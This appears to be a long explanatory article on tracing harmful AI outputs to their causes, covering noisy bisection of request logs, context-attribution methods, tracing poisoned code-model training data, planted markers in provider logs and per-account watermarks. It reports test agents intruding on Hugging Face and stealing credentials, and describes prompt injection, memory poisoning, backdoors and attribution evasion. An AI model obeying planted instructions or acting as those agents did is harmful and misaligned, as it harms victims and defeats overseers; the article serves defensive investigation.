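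Good starting probabilities reduce the number of tests here too. Suppose a review flags 1,000 of the million requests, and the investigator is 90% sure that the triggering request is among them. Finding it then takes about 11.4 bits of information instead of 20, so if 10% of test results are wrong, the number of tests falls from about 38 to 22.

Errors increase the number of pooled tests needed in the same proportion. For the ten harmful requests in the example log, the minimum rises from 178 tests to about 334 with a 10% error rate. Scarlett (2018) discusses this minimum for several harmful items in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* and shows that no design can always reach it.

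### When the harmful output recurs only sometimes

Often only one of the two replay results is unreliable. Suppose the harmful output never occurs without the triggering request, but recurs in only 20% of replays that include it. A single recurrence then proves that the replay included the triggering request, but a clean replay is only weak evidence that the request was absent. Google has the reverse problem, because its investigators can trust a pass but not a failure.

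*bayesian bisection* (2024) describes a software fault of this kind, which appeared only in some long test runs. A ten-step search would have taken about four days. If one run had missed the fault by chance, the search would have continued in the wrong part of the history.

If the harmful output recurs in 20% of replays that include the triggering request, the chance that *r* such replays are all clean is 0.8^*r*. That chance is 80% after one replay and 11% after ten, and it takes 21 replays to fall below 1%.

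Even 21 clean replays per step are too few for a whole search. A search through a million requests takes 20 steps, and on average about ten of them replay the triggering request. Each of those ten has almost a 1% chance of a miss, so the total risk is about 9%. Requiring 31 clean replays reduces it to about 1%. The search then takes about 360 replays on average, because steps that include the triggering request need only about five replays before the output recurs, and the rest need all 31.

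A Bayesian search can do better by combining weak evidence from successive replays. If the triggering request is equally likely to be in either half of the log, one clean replay of the first half lowers the probability that the request is there only from 50% to 44%. But later replays can add to this evidence even if they stop at a different request. Gretta and Price's formula for tests with unequal error rates gives a minimum of about 175 replays for this case.

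Splitting the probability in half is also no longer best. At a recurrence rate of 20%, a replay provides the most information if it has about a 38% chance of including the triggering request. Henderson and colleagues tried a similar adjustment for Google's tests but found no measurable benefit.

The investigator also has to know the recurrence rate. Suppose the output recurs in four of 20 replays of the whole log. The true rate could easily be 10% instead of 20%, and 21 replays that included the triggering request would then all come out clean 11% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the investigator would need 459 clean replays to reduce the chance of missing the request below 1%. Haben and colleagues cite earlier work in which exposing some flaky tests took up to 10,000 reruns.

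*Git Bayesect* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the rates during the search. It starts with a rough guess, which might count as much as eight positive results and two negative ones, and updates it after each test. The tool also works when the bad outcome sometimes occurs before the change, as long as it becomes more common afterwards.

That case can require a great many replays. For example, if a single request raised the rate of harmful answers from 34% to 47% (the averages Feng and colleagues measured without and with updates), finding it among a million requests would take about 1,600 replays.

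All these numbers assume that the replays are independent, which they may not be. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) reports that 75% of the flaky tests it examined tended to fail together with others, in clusters that averaged 13.5 tests. Replays could also share a cause. For example, if the harmful output depends on a web service that is down for an hour, every replay in that hour may be clean.

Spreading replays over several days can help, as Google's second check after 17 hours did. The investigator should also measure the recurrence rate in the same environment where the search runs, since *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) argues that flakiness depends on where a test runs as well as on its code.

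### When the effect doesn't last

The search assumes that a request's effect on the system lasts at least until the flagged output. This is usually reasonable for code, because a fault remains until somebody removes it. But a request's effect may disappear much sooner. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, each session ended with the service discarding everything the model had learned.

Suppose request 300,000 in the example log led an assistant to save a harmful note, which somebody deleted after request 600,000. Request 900,000 then led it to save another, which caused the flagged output at the end of the log. An investigator who tests the system as it was after request 500,000 sees a harmful output and searches the first half. The search ends at request 300,000, which caused harmful behaviour but not the flagged output.

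Every test in this search gave a correct result, so repeating the tests wouldn't reveal the mistake. The investigator can detect it by also testing the system at several points between the named request and the flagged output. If the system behaves well after request 700,000, the effect of request 300,000 didn't last.

If the effect has gone by the time the investigation begins, the current system will behave normally, and the investigator has to restore it to its state at the time of the flagged output. If the system keeps nothing after a session ends, only earlier requests in the same session can be responsible. The sessions in Feng and colleagues' experiments had 11 earlier requests, so four tests would be enough if every result were correct.

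An effect can also build up over many requests. Gretta and Price's method handles this case if the probability of the harmful output never falls from one request to the next. It finds roughly where that probability crosses a chosen level, such as 50%, but the request at that point may have contributed no more than the ones before it.

Before naming a request as the cause, the investigator should remove it from the log and replay the rest. If the harmful output recurs about as often, the request was probably not needed, although this test can mislead when several requests have an effect only in combination.

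## Removing parts and running again: tracing an output to texts in a long context

A search in time order relies on requests arriving one after another and changing the system as they come. But a model may also have hundreds of texts in its context at once, such as web pages, chat messages or notes from earlier sessions. If its answer is harmful or wrong, the investigator must find which texts caused it. Researchers call this context traceback or context attribution.

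### Removing sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed an early method, which divides the context into sentences and works as follows:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, each with a 50% chance.
2. Give the model the remaining sentences and the original question, and calculate how likely it is to produce the original answer.
3. Repeat this with new random selections.
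4. Fit a formula that predicts this likelihood from which sentences were present.

In step 2, the investigator can run the model once over the original answer to get the probability *p* of the whole answer, because language models calculate a probability for every possible next word. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, which avoids the many repeats that ordinary replays need when an output recurs only sometimes. However, *p* covers only the original wording and leaves out harmful answers phrased differently. The investigator can reduce this problem by tracing a single phrase of the answer.

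The formula is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*1 × *x*1 + *w*2 × *x*2 + …

where each *x* is 1 if the sentence was present and 0 if not. The weight *w* is the sentence's score. The left side can take any value, unlike a probability, which makes it easier to fit. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences turned out to be mainly responsible. Removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs.

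This is a fixed design with random pools, like the designs used to find who is attacking an overloaded server, except that each test returns a probability instead of a yes or no.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish texts that cause a model to make a statement from texts that support the statement. If the model makes an error because it misreads a sentence, that sentence caused the error but doesn't support it. If the model answers from what it learned in training, no sentence in the context should get a high score.

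### Four requests, two of them responsible

Suppose a model has four requests in its context when it gives a harmful answer, and requests 2 and 3 are responsible. Each might contain an instruction that produces the answer by itself. Or the answer might need both, as when request 2 is an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase and request 3 gives the phrase.

The table shows which requests each method names, and how many replays it needs, if the output either recurs or doesn't.

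| Method | Either request is enough | Both are needed | Replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one request at a time | none | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Run each request alone | 2 and 3 | none | 4 |
| Halving | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Delta debugging | 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 or 9 |
| Exact Shapley scores | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 15 |

Halving leads to the worst mistake. When the harmful output depends on both requests, replaying requests 1 and 2 doesn't produce it, so the investigator concludes that the cause is request 3 or 4. Replaying request 3 doesn't produce it either, so the investigator blames request 4, which played no part in it.

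Delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program, avoids this by testing both halves. If one half reproduces the output, the search continues in that half. If neither does, the investigator cuts the requests into smaller pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the requests with each piece removed in turn. Whenever the output recurs, the investigator drops every request that was not in that replay. The search ends when removing any single remaining request would stop the output.

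If the output needs both requests 2 and 3, it doesn't appear when the investigator replays 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or any request alone. It does appear when 2, 3 and 4 are replayed together, so the investigator drops request 1. Replaying 2 and 4 doesn't produce the output, but replaying 2 and 3 does, so those two remain. This takes nine replays. In a log of a million requests, finding two that are needed together would take up to about 150 replays, compared with at most about 40 for a single cause.

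When either request 2 or request 3 is enough to produce the answer, delta debugging stops after finding one of them. If it finds request 2, the investigator has to remove that request and search again, which takes four more replays to find request 3 and confirm that requests 1 and 4 don't produce the answer.

In this case, neither request 2 nor request 3 meets the definition of a triggering request, because either one alone would have produced the answer. It makes more sense to treat the pair as the cause, since removing both would have prevented the answer.

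### Sharing the credit

Shapley scores, which come from game theory, give credit to both requests in either case. Imagine adding the requests to an empty context one by one in a random order. Each request gets credit for the change in the output's probability when it arrives, and its score is the average over all orders. If *v*(*R*) is the probability of the output with the set of requests *R*, the score of request *i* is

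average over all orders of [*v*(requests before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(requests before *i*)]

The first of the two requests to be added gets all the credit when either is enough, and the second to be added gets it when both are needed. Requests 2 and 3 therefore score ½ each in both cases, and the others score zero.

Because the scores are the same, they don't show whether removing one request would have prevented the harm. One more replay, without request 2, shows whether it would have.

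Exact scores require replaying every possible subset, which is impossible for more than a few dozen requests. Investigators therefore use a limited number of random orders, each of which takes one replay per request. With too few orders, a responsible request may get no credit by chance. Suppose the log contains five copies of a harmful instruction, any one of which is enough to cause the output. A copy gets credit only when it comes before the other four, so its chance of getting none is 33% with five orders and about 1% with 20. For the example log, 20 orders would take 20 million replays.

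### Scoring groups instead of single texts

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduced this cost by scoring groups of texts and discarding the weakest. The investigator first chooses how many texts to name, *K*. With 200 texts and *K* = 5, the search goes like this:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of 25 texts.
2. Calculate a score for each group, treating the group as a single item.
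3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in two, which gives ten groups of 12 or 13 texts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining group is a single text.

With 20 random orders, this takes at most 1,160 replays, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 texts separately. The later replays are also shorter because the discarded texts stay out, so the model reads about a ninth as much text.

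Unlike halving, the search can find two texts that are needed together. If they are in different groups, each group gets credit in the orders where the other comes before it, so the search is likely to keep both. Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible text if any one of them is enough to cause the output, or if all of them are needed. The proof assumes exact Shapley scores, an output that either occurs or doesn't, and a *K* at least as large as the number of responsible texts.

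TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of a group's credits. When two texts are needed together, each gets zero credit in about half the orders, and including those zeros would understate its importance. TracLLM also scores each group by running the model on that group alone and by removing only that group, then uses the highest of the three scores.

### Using attention instead of repeated removal

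Wang and colleagues later developed AttnTrace, which uses the attention weights a language model already calculates when it processes text. These weights determine how much each earlier token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the processing of a new one. AttnTrace runs the context and the harmful answer through the model, then examines the attention weights between the answer's tokens and those in each text.

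Averaging the weights over a text works less well, for two reasons. Attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the others are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore uses only the five tokens in each text with the highest weights. Attention also spreads out when several texts push the model towards the same answer, which makes each text look less important, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of 40% of the texts and averages the results. If there are five copies of an instruction, a selection contains two of them on average.

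The model reads about 12 times the length of the context in total, however many texts it contains. But attention to a text isn't direct evidence that the text caused the answer, so the investigator still needs a replay without the text to check whether the answer changes.

### Accuracy and time

Both papers tested their methods on attacks with known malicious texts. In the tests on long documents, the researchers picked five random places in each document, inserted an instruction at each to give a particular wrong answer, then cut the document into 100-word passages. In the tests on retrieved texts, they added five false texts per question to a database of millions of texts, and the system fetched 50 of them to answer each question. Every method had to name five texts.

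The table shows the results for one data set of each kind, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. MuSiQue consists of Wikipedia passages, with about 11,200 words per document. HotpotQA is a set of questions with a database of 5.2 million texts. In HotpotQA, precision equals the share of malicious texts found, because there were five to find.

| Method | MuSiQue: precision | MuSiQue: share found | MuSiQue: seconds | HotpotQA: precision | HotpotQA: seconds |
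|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one text at a time | 17% | 13% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Run each text alone | 94% | 77% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 68% | 55% | 456 | 75% | 146 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 72% | 60% | 411 | 74% | 170 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

Some of the inserted instructions in MuSiQue spanned two passages, so there were about six malicious passages on average. A method that names five passages could find at most about 82% of them, and AttnTrace came close to that.

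Removing one text at a time did badly because the model still produced the answer from the other copies. ContextCite probably had the same problem. If any one of five copies is enough to produce the answer, a random removal leaves at least one in place 97% of the time.

Running each text alone took four seconds and did as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue, but only because every planted text worked by itself. Wang and colleagues also tested pairs of texts that worked only together, using GPT-4o-mini. Running each text alone found only 14% of the malicious texts in the long documents and 36% in the retrieved ones, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM on such pairs, in a small fraction of the time.

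Longer contexts slow some methods much more than others. The documents in another data set, NarrativeQA, were 64% longer than those in MuSiQue. Removing one text at a time took 2.4 times as long on NarrativeQA as on MuSiQue, because there were more texts to remove and each run had to process more text. Shapley took 2.3 times as long, AttnTrace twice as long and TracLLM 1.6 times as long. In a single trial with 40,000 words, Shapley with 20 orders took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

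A less demanding approach is to ask a model which texts led to the answer. GPT-4o found 88% of the false texts in HotpotQA this way, more than TracLLM. But when the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each one, GPT-4o found only 55%. An investigator who relies on this method would miss many texts from attackers who expected an investigation.

### Removing innocent texts from the list

A method that always names five texts makes at least four false attributions if only one is responsible. When only one retrieved text was malicious, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, but its precision was only 18%.

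Replaying the request without the five texts shows whether the list includes enough of the causes. In MuSiQue, with three copies of the instruction, removing the texts reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. If the harmful answer persists, the investigator can discard those five and search again. With ten copies, repeating the process took 2.1 searches on average and found 80% of the malicious passages with 93% precision.

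The investigator can then put the five removed texts back one at a time. Five replays show which texts bring back the harmful answer on their own, and ten more test every pair. This takes very little work compared with the search and rules out most of the texts that didn't contribute to the answer.

### When logged requests are part of the context

These methods can trace an output to logged requests if the system saved the requests and later put them into the model's context. For example, an assistant might keep a memory that all its users share, or search past support conversations before it answers.

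Wang and colleagues tested this with an agent that works with health records and learns from stored examples of earlier tasks. They planted three examples in its memory that made it delete data when a question contained a certain phrase. The agent retrieved 50 examples for each question. TracLLM found at least 98% of the malicious ones, and removing the texts it identified cut the attack's success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%.

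The investigator has to search only the texts the model read. If an assistant's store holds all million requests from the example log but the assistant retrieved only 50 of them for the flagged answer, the investigator checks those 50. If the assistant recorded what it retrieved, the investigator can look them up. Otherwise, the investigator has to return the store to its earlier state and repeat the retrieval.

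Deleting a request from the context tests whether it caused this answer, while deleting it from the store tests whether the problem is fixed. When one of the 50 texts is gone from the store, the system retrieves another in its place, which could be another copy of the same attack.

Tracing an agent's harmful action may take several searches in a row. If the action came from one of the agent's own notes, the investigator can treat that note as an output and trace it to the texts the agent had read before writing it.

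None of this helps with requests that the model never read together, such as those of different customers whose sessions a service keeps separate.

### Tracing one model's answer with another

AttnTrace needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer to outsiders. TracLLM can work without the probabilities by comparing the wording of new answers with the original, but it then has to generate an answer for every replay. An outside investigator may therefore use an open model as a substitute. But the substitute may respond to different texts than the original model did, so the search would explain why the substitute might have given that answer, rather than why the original did.

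Wang and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B trace answers from six closed models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With three copies of the instruction in each long document, AttnTrace found 87–92% of the malicious passages, compared with 93% when it traced Llama's own answers. For retrieved texts, it found 93–100%, compared with 97% for Llama's own answers. With GPT-5, removing the texts AttnTrace identified reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero in the long documents. For retrieved texts, the success rate fell from 42% to 4%, the same as without an attack.

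In a real case, Google's search assistant advised someone whose cheese kept sliding off their pizza to mix glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke on Reddit, an online forum. Wang and colleagues collected 303 comments from the thread and used Llama in place of Google's Gemini. When they had TracLLM search the comments for one responsible text, it picked out the joke.

This evidence is encouraging, but all of these cases were fairly easy. The planted texts stated the wrong answer or told the model to give it, so almost any model would connect them to that answer. Searching the thread for the word "glue" would have found the joke. The objection is more serious when the original model misread a text that the substitute would read correctly. The substitute would then give the answer a low probability whichever texts were present, and small differences between the scores would mean little.

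An investigator can detect this by checking the probability the substitute assigns to the answer given the full context. If it is very low, the substitute is probably a poor choice. The result is also worth confirming on the original model by removing the few identified texts and asking again. This takes only a handful of replays, and an outsider can do it through the ordinary paid service as long as the company still offers the model.

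### When requests have become training data

Some companies train their models on what users send, so a harmful output may come from requests that the model learned from months earlier and that are no longer in any context. To test whether one of these requests was responsible, the investigator would have to retrain the model without it. Even 20 such tests would usually be far too expensive.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, avoid retraining by looking for training data that resembles the harmful output. Their system, CodeTracer, works on models that complete computer code. An attacker puts files on a public site that teach the model to write insecure code after a certain trigger, such as a particular comment. When a user reports an insecure completion, CodeTracer searches the training files in three steps:

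1. A language model describes the insecure code in a fixed format called a fingerprint, which covers what the code does, why it is dangerous and how someone might disguise it.
2. A smaller model converts the insecure code, and every function in every training file, into lists of numbers that are similar when the code is similar. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the best-matching function.
3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it has the same unsafe behaviour.

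The search is therefore a match test followed by a review test. Gao and colleagues tested it on eight kinds of attack and three kinds of insecure code, such as code that skips the security check on a web connection. The training data contained 80,000 clean files and usually 20 malicious ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the malicious files. It took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per reported completion.

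CodeTracer wrongly named between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, a false-positive rate that the paper correctly rounds to 0.00. With 20 malicious files to find, its precision was about 22–44%, so most of the files it named were clean. In one attack, which used 140 malicious files, precision was about 73–83%. Some of the wrongly named files may contain the same insecure code, written by an ordinary programmer rather than an attacker.

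CodeTracer also missed at most 2% of the malicious files when the researchers increased the number of clean files to 8 million. The initial selection passes only 500 files to the review, which limits the number of false attributions. But with 20 malicious files, up to 480 clean files could still be wrongly blamed, and the paper gives only the rounded rate for this test.

After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, down from between 17% and 89%. The list must therefore have included nearly all the files that mattered, but this doesn't show that every file on it was responsible. Losing a few dozen clean files out of 80,000 hardly matters to a company that only wants to repair its model, but a company that suspends the accounts behind the listed files could suspend users who did nothing wrong.

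When several attackers teach a model the same insecure behaviour, a file can also resemble the harmful output without having caused it. Gao and colleagues put files from four attacks into the training data, used the trigger of only one, and report that CodeTracer identified the true source. It found at least 98% of the right files, but its reported false-positive rate of 0.00 doesn't show that it ruled out the other three attacks. Even if it had named all 60 of their files, the rate would have been under 0.1% and would still have appeared as 0.00.

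CodeTracer missed only 2% of the malicious files when three pieces of code were each harmless but unsafe in combination. It also remained effective when attackers padded their code with irrelevant functions or added comments telling the reviewing model to ignore the code. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could submit a made-up report to direct suspicion at innocent files, and they suggest that a person should check reports first.

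On the same task, ContextCite, TracLLM and AttnTrace each missed between 58% and 99% of the malicious files. This is unsurprising, because those methods test what a model does with texts in its context, and the trained model no longer has the files there.

A provider could do the same with requests it has used for training, by describing the harmful output and searching the log for requests that show the same behaviour. This would probably work best when the model repeats what it learned fairly directly, as with code. If the harmful behaviour came from requests that look quite different from the output, this search could miss them all.

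## Searching a provider's logs for a marker or for the output itself

The attack on Hugging Face mentioned at the start took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents behind the attack and had their records. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but nobody connected it to those records until 20 July.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. According to a technical report that OpenAI published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nobody yet connected this activity with Hugging Face.

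The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

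The credentials worked like an accidental marker. Each was a string of characters that would hardly ever occur twice by chance, and both companies had it in their evidence. But the companies made the connection a week after the attack had ended, and only because the agents had kept copies and OpenAI was investigating a different alert.

### Planting a marker on purpose

Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol meant to make such a connection quickly. An investigator plants a marker, like the code in the earlier support message example, in something the agent will read, notes the time and asks the provider to search the sessions active around then. If the agent is about to visit a page or open a file, the investigator can put the marker there, and a program can record when the agent reads it.

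The investigator acts for the victim and must be someone the provider has already approved, such as a police agency. After a match, the provider acts on the account, for example by warning its owner, or gives the owner's details to the investigator if there is a legal basis.

The marker reaches the provider's log even if the agent's owner doesn't cooperate, because the agent sends what it has read to the model when deciding what to do next.

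The investigator may not know which provider hosts the model and may have to ask several. Each provider also has to search the right records. In the Hugging Face case, a search limited to customers' sessions would have found nothing, because the agents were part of an internal test.

### Exact text and meaning

An exact-text marker is a string that the provider can search for exactly as written. The code in the earlier example, RMA-7T4Q19, ends in six letters or digits, so about 2.2 billion codes are possible. Even if every request in the example log contained a random code of this form, the chance that any of them matched this one would be about 1 in 2,200.

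A code on a public page can still lead to the wrong account, because every other agent that reads the page also sends the code to its provider. The investigator can avoid this by showing each visitor a different code.

Exact codes are less useful if the text changes before the model reads it. Many web agents simplify pages first, which can remove a code by accident. Chocron and colleagues tried seven common ways of preparing pages. Codes in the visible text nearly always survived the simpler methods, and each kind of visible code survived more than 60% of the time even when a model chose what to keep.

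A marker of meaning is a feature that can remain when the wording changes. In a conversation, the investigator might keep asking rhetorical questions or return to the same topic. A web page might read like a small local business's site. The provider can't find such features by searching for a string, so it runs a classifier, a small model trained to recognise them.

Many innocent people ask rhetorical questions, so one such marker is weak evidence. The investigator therefore picks *k* markers at random from a longer list and plants all of them. A session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of the *k*. If several sessions match, the provider ranks them and a person reviews the list.

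### Three tests of the protocol

Chocron and colleagues tested markers of meaning in conversations, on web pages and in hacking exercises. The conversations were chats and forum threads that a model wrote from 42 scenarios, half harmless and half malicious. The 10,000 web pages came from a public archive. In the hacking exercises, an agent tried to find a hidden piece of text on each of 15 practice websites.

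The table shows how the rule performed when nobody tried to remove the markers.

| Test | Markers planted (*k*) | Matches required (*m*) | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | nearly 100% | about 1% |
| Forum threads | 20 | 13 | about 73% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | nearly 100% | 0% of about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 7 | 5 | 100% | 3.8%, based on 150 sessions |

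The forum threads were harder because they were longer, which gave unmarked threads more opportunities to show some of the features by chance.

The rule made no false matches on the web pages, but 7,000 pages are too few to show how it would do in a large search. If the true rate of false matches were 0.04%, a search of 100,000 sessions would produce about 40 of them, yet a test of 7,000 pages would find none about 6% of the time.

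The result for the hacking exercises may be a little too favourable because, as the researchers acknowledge, they chose the classifier's threshold for reporting a marker after seeing how each option performed.

They also tested agents whose operators altered incoming text to avoid being traced. Exact codes became unreliable in conversations, while markers of meaning survived much more often. The provider missed more of these agents when it required more matches.

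Chocron and colleagues argue that this kind of evasion makes the agent less effective, because an operator who removes everything that might be a marker also removes information the agent needs. In one test with exact codes, the agent completed only 4 of 45 hacking runs when a filter screened for markers, compared with 23 of 45 without it. The evidence is weaker for markers of meaning. With these markers planted and no filter, the agent's success rate varied from 21% to 50% across runs, compared with 46% on unmarked sites, so a moderate drop caused by filtering would be hard to tell from chance.

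A search for exact codes is fast. It took about half as long when the researchers searched the text as tokens, which is how a provider already stores it, instead of letter by letter. The provider can also divide the sessions among many machines. The largest search in the speed test covered 13,000 sessions, far fewer than a big provider may have running at once, but nothing in the method suggests that a larger search would be difficult. Searching for markers of meaning takes more work because the classifier has to process every session in the window, either during the search or earlier, when the provider stores the session.

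### How many false matches to expect

Suppose that each marker occurs naturally in a share *p* of sessions, independently of the others. The probability that an unmarked session shows exactly *j* of the *k* markers is then

*k*!/(*j*!(*k* − *j*)!) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*)

An unmarked session matches if *j* is at least *m*. The expected number of false matches is therefore the number of sessions in the window times the sum of these probabilities from *j* = *m* to *j* = *k*.

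If nine markers each occur independently in 5% of sessions, the chance that an unrelated session matches at least six of them is about 1.15 in a million. A provider that requires six matches should therefore expect about 0.12 false matches in a window of 100,000 sessions.

Requiring more matches also raises the chance of missing the right session. The last column of the table assumes that the classifier finds each planted marker 80% of the time.

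| Matches required, out of 9 | Expected false matches in 100,000 sessions | Chance of finding the marked session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,975 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 7,121 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 836 | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 64 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 91% |
| 7 | 0.003 | 74% |

A narrower time window reduces false matches proportionally. If the investigator knows the time precisely enough to search 10,000 sessions instead of 100,000, requiring five matches leaves about 0.33 false matches and finds the right session 98% of the time.

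Asking several providers raises the chance of implicating an innocent session. Suppose the investigator asks four providers, each with 100,000 sessions in the window, and only one of them hosts the agent. With six matches required, there is about a 29% chance that at least one of the other three names an innocent session. If the agent's provider misses the marked session, the innocent one may be the only match anyone reports.

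If the agent stays in contact, the investigator can plant nine new markers later and require the same account to match in both rounds. Requiring only four matches out of nine in a single round would give 64 expected false matches, which is far too many. Requiring four in both rounds reduces that to about 0.04, if each account has one session in each window and chance matches in the two rounds are independent. The right account still passes both rounds more than 99% of the time. A single round requiring six matches would give more expected false matches and miss the right account more often.

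### Markers that occur together

These estimates can be far too low if the same sessions tend to show many of the markers. Suppose that 1% of customers write in a formal, old-fashioned style, and that each of the nine markers appears in 60% of their sessions and 4.4% of everyone else's. The overall average is still 5%.

The formal writers account for 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions in the window, and 48% of those 1,000 sessions show at least six markers. The search therefore produces about 480 false matches instead of 0.12. The investigator could not have foreseen this from the individual markers, since each still occurs in 5% of sessions.

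Real measurements from the hacking exercises show the same problem. Chocron and colleagues report how many of their 28 markers the classifier found in an unmarked session on average, and how often such a session matched at least five of seven chosen markers. The middle column of the table shows how often such matches would have occurred if the markers had been independent, calculated from the averages.

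| Markers found in an average unmarked session | False matches if independent | False matches measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 of 28 | 0.003% | 1.4% |
| 3.3 of 28 | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| 6.3 of 28 | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 11.9 of 28 | 12% | 20.4% |

The estimate is furthest off in the first row, where it is too low by a factor of about 400. A provider would most like to operate there because false matches are lowest. In a window of 100,000 sessions, the provider would expect about three false matches and get about 1,400. The measured rates come from only 150 unmarked sessions, so the exact factor is uncertain, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

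The list includes shop catalogues, wholesale businesses and pages with many menus. These markers occur together because a page with one of these features is likely to have another.

Choosing largely unrelated markers helps prevent false matches. A provider can also measure how often they occur by running the same search on sessions from shortly before the investigator planted the markers, where any match must be false. If there are hundreds, the investigator needs different markers or a higher *m*. Even if a search of 100,000 earlier sessions finds nothing, there could still be about three false matches in the next 100,000.

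### Searching for text nobody planted

If the agent has stopped before anyone complains, a marker doesn't help, and the investigator can search only for text that the victim has and that the log may also contain.

Chocron and colleagues point out that an ordinary passage can serve as an exact marker if it is long enough to be unique among the sessions searched. The passage can be something the agent read. For example, someone who replied to a fraudulent message could give the investigator that reply. If the agent passed the reply to its model unchanged, it is in the provider's log.

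The victim may also have text that the agent wrote. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to search for it. The provider stores everything its model writes. When someone submits a text, the provider finds the most similar stored output and accepts it as a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

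In one test, a search of 15 million stored outputs from a language model that is small by today's standards recognised 80–97% of the model's texts after another model had reworded them. It wrongly matched 1% of texts written by people. The test's purpose was to tell whether a model had written a text, but in a log that records accounts, the matching entry also shows who received it.

The effect of a 1% false-match rate on the example log depends on what the rate measures. If it applies to each comparison between the flagged output and a stored one, a search of a million entries produces about 10,000 false matches. At most one entry is the right one, so the precision would be at most about 0.01%. To produce only one expected false match, the rate would have to be one in a million.

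Krishna and colleagues' 1% false positive rate applies to the whole search. A text the model never wrote has a 1% chance of matching at least one of the 15 million outputs, which implies fewer than one false match per billion comparisons. A 1% rate is good enough for an investigator with one text that almost certainly came from this provider.

A false-match rate of about 1% is less reassuring when the provider checks every suspicious text it receives. Suppose the public reports 1,000 texts, ten of which came from this provider's model, and the search recognises 90% of the model's texts. It finds nine of the ten and wrongly matches about ten of the other 990, so more than half of the matches are false.

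Even a correct match may not identify the person who did the harm. A model may give nearly the same polite payment reminder to fifty customers, only one of whom uses it for fraud, so the text alone matches all fifty accounts. Investigators can rule out any account that received the text only after the fraudulent message was sent. A stranger may also have copied the text after someone else published it.

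The provider has little output to search for when the victim never sees any text from the model, as with the company described at the start whose server was flooded. If some of the requests the company received contain unusual addresses or file names, the provider can search for those among the commands in its log.

### A different watermark for each account

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's output. In the most common kind, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words in a text, because a watermarked text contains more of them than an ordinary text should.

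A watermark can identify the account that requested a text if the provider gives each account its own key. Chocron and colleagues object that a watermark shows at best which model wrote the text, which is true if all customers share one key. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach designed watermarks that identify individual users in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). Tracing a user with their scheme takes a longer passage than showing that the model wrote the text.

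To trace a text to an account, the provider has to test every account's key, and each test is another chance of a false match. Suppose each key marks half the vocabulary as green and the text has 200 words. With the wrong key, about 100 words will be green by chance. If the provider only needs to detect a watermark shared by all customers, 117 green words are enough for a false-positive rate of 1%.

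With a million accounts, that threshold would wrongly match about 10,000 of them. The provider must require 134 green words to reduce the expected number of false matches to about one, and 140 to reduce it below 0.01. In a 50-word text, 42 words must be green to keep the expected number below one. Few watermarks could make that many words green without making the writing noticeably worse.

Watermarks of this kind survive light editing but often disappear when another model rewords the text. They can't help when the victim sees only traffic. Their main advantage is that the provider can trace a text to an account while storing only a list of accounts and keys, although it then can't see the request that produced the text.

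### Privacy and how long to keep the log

All these searches process the sessions of people who have done nothing wrong. The intrusion is fairly small when a program looks for an exact code, because staff see only the sessions that contain it. A search for markers of meaning is more intrusive, since a classifier has to analyse how everyone in the window writes and reviewers may have to read many false matches.

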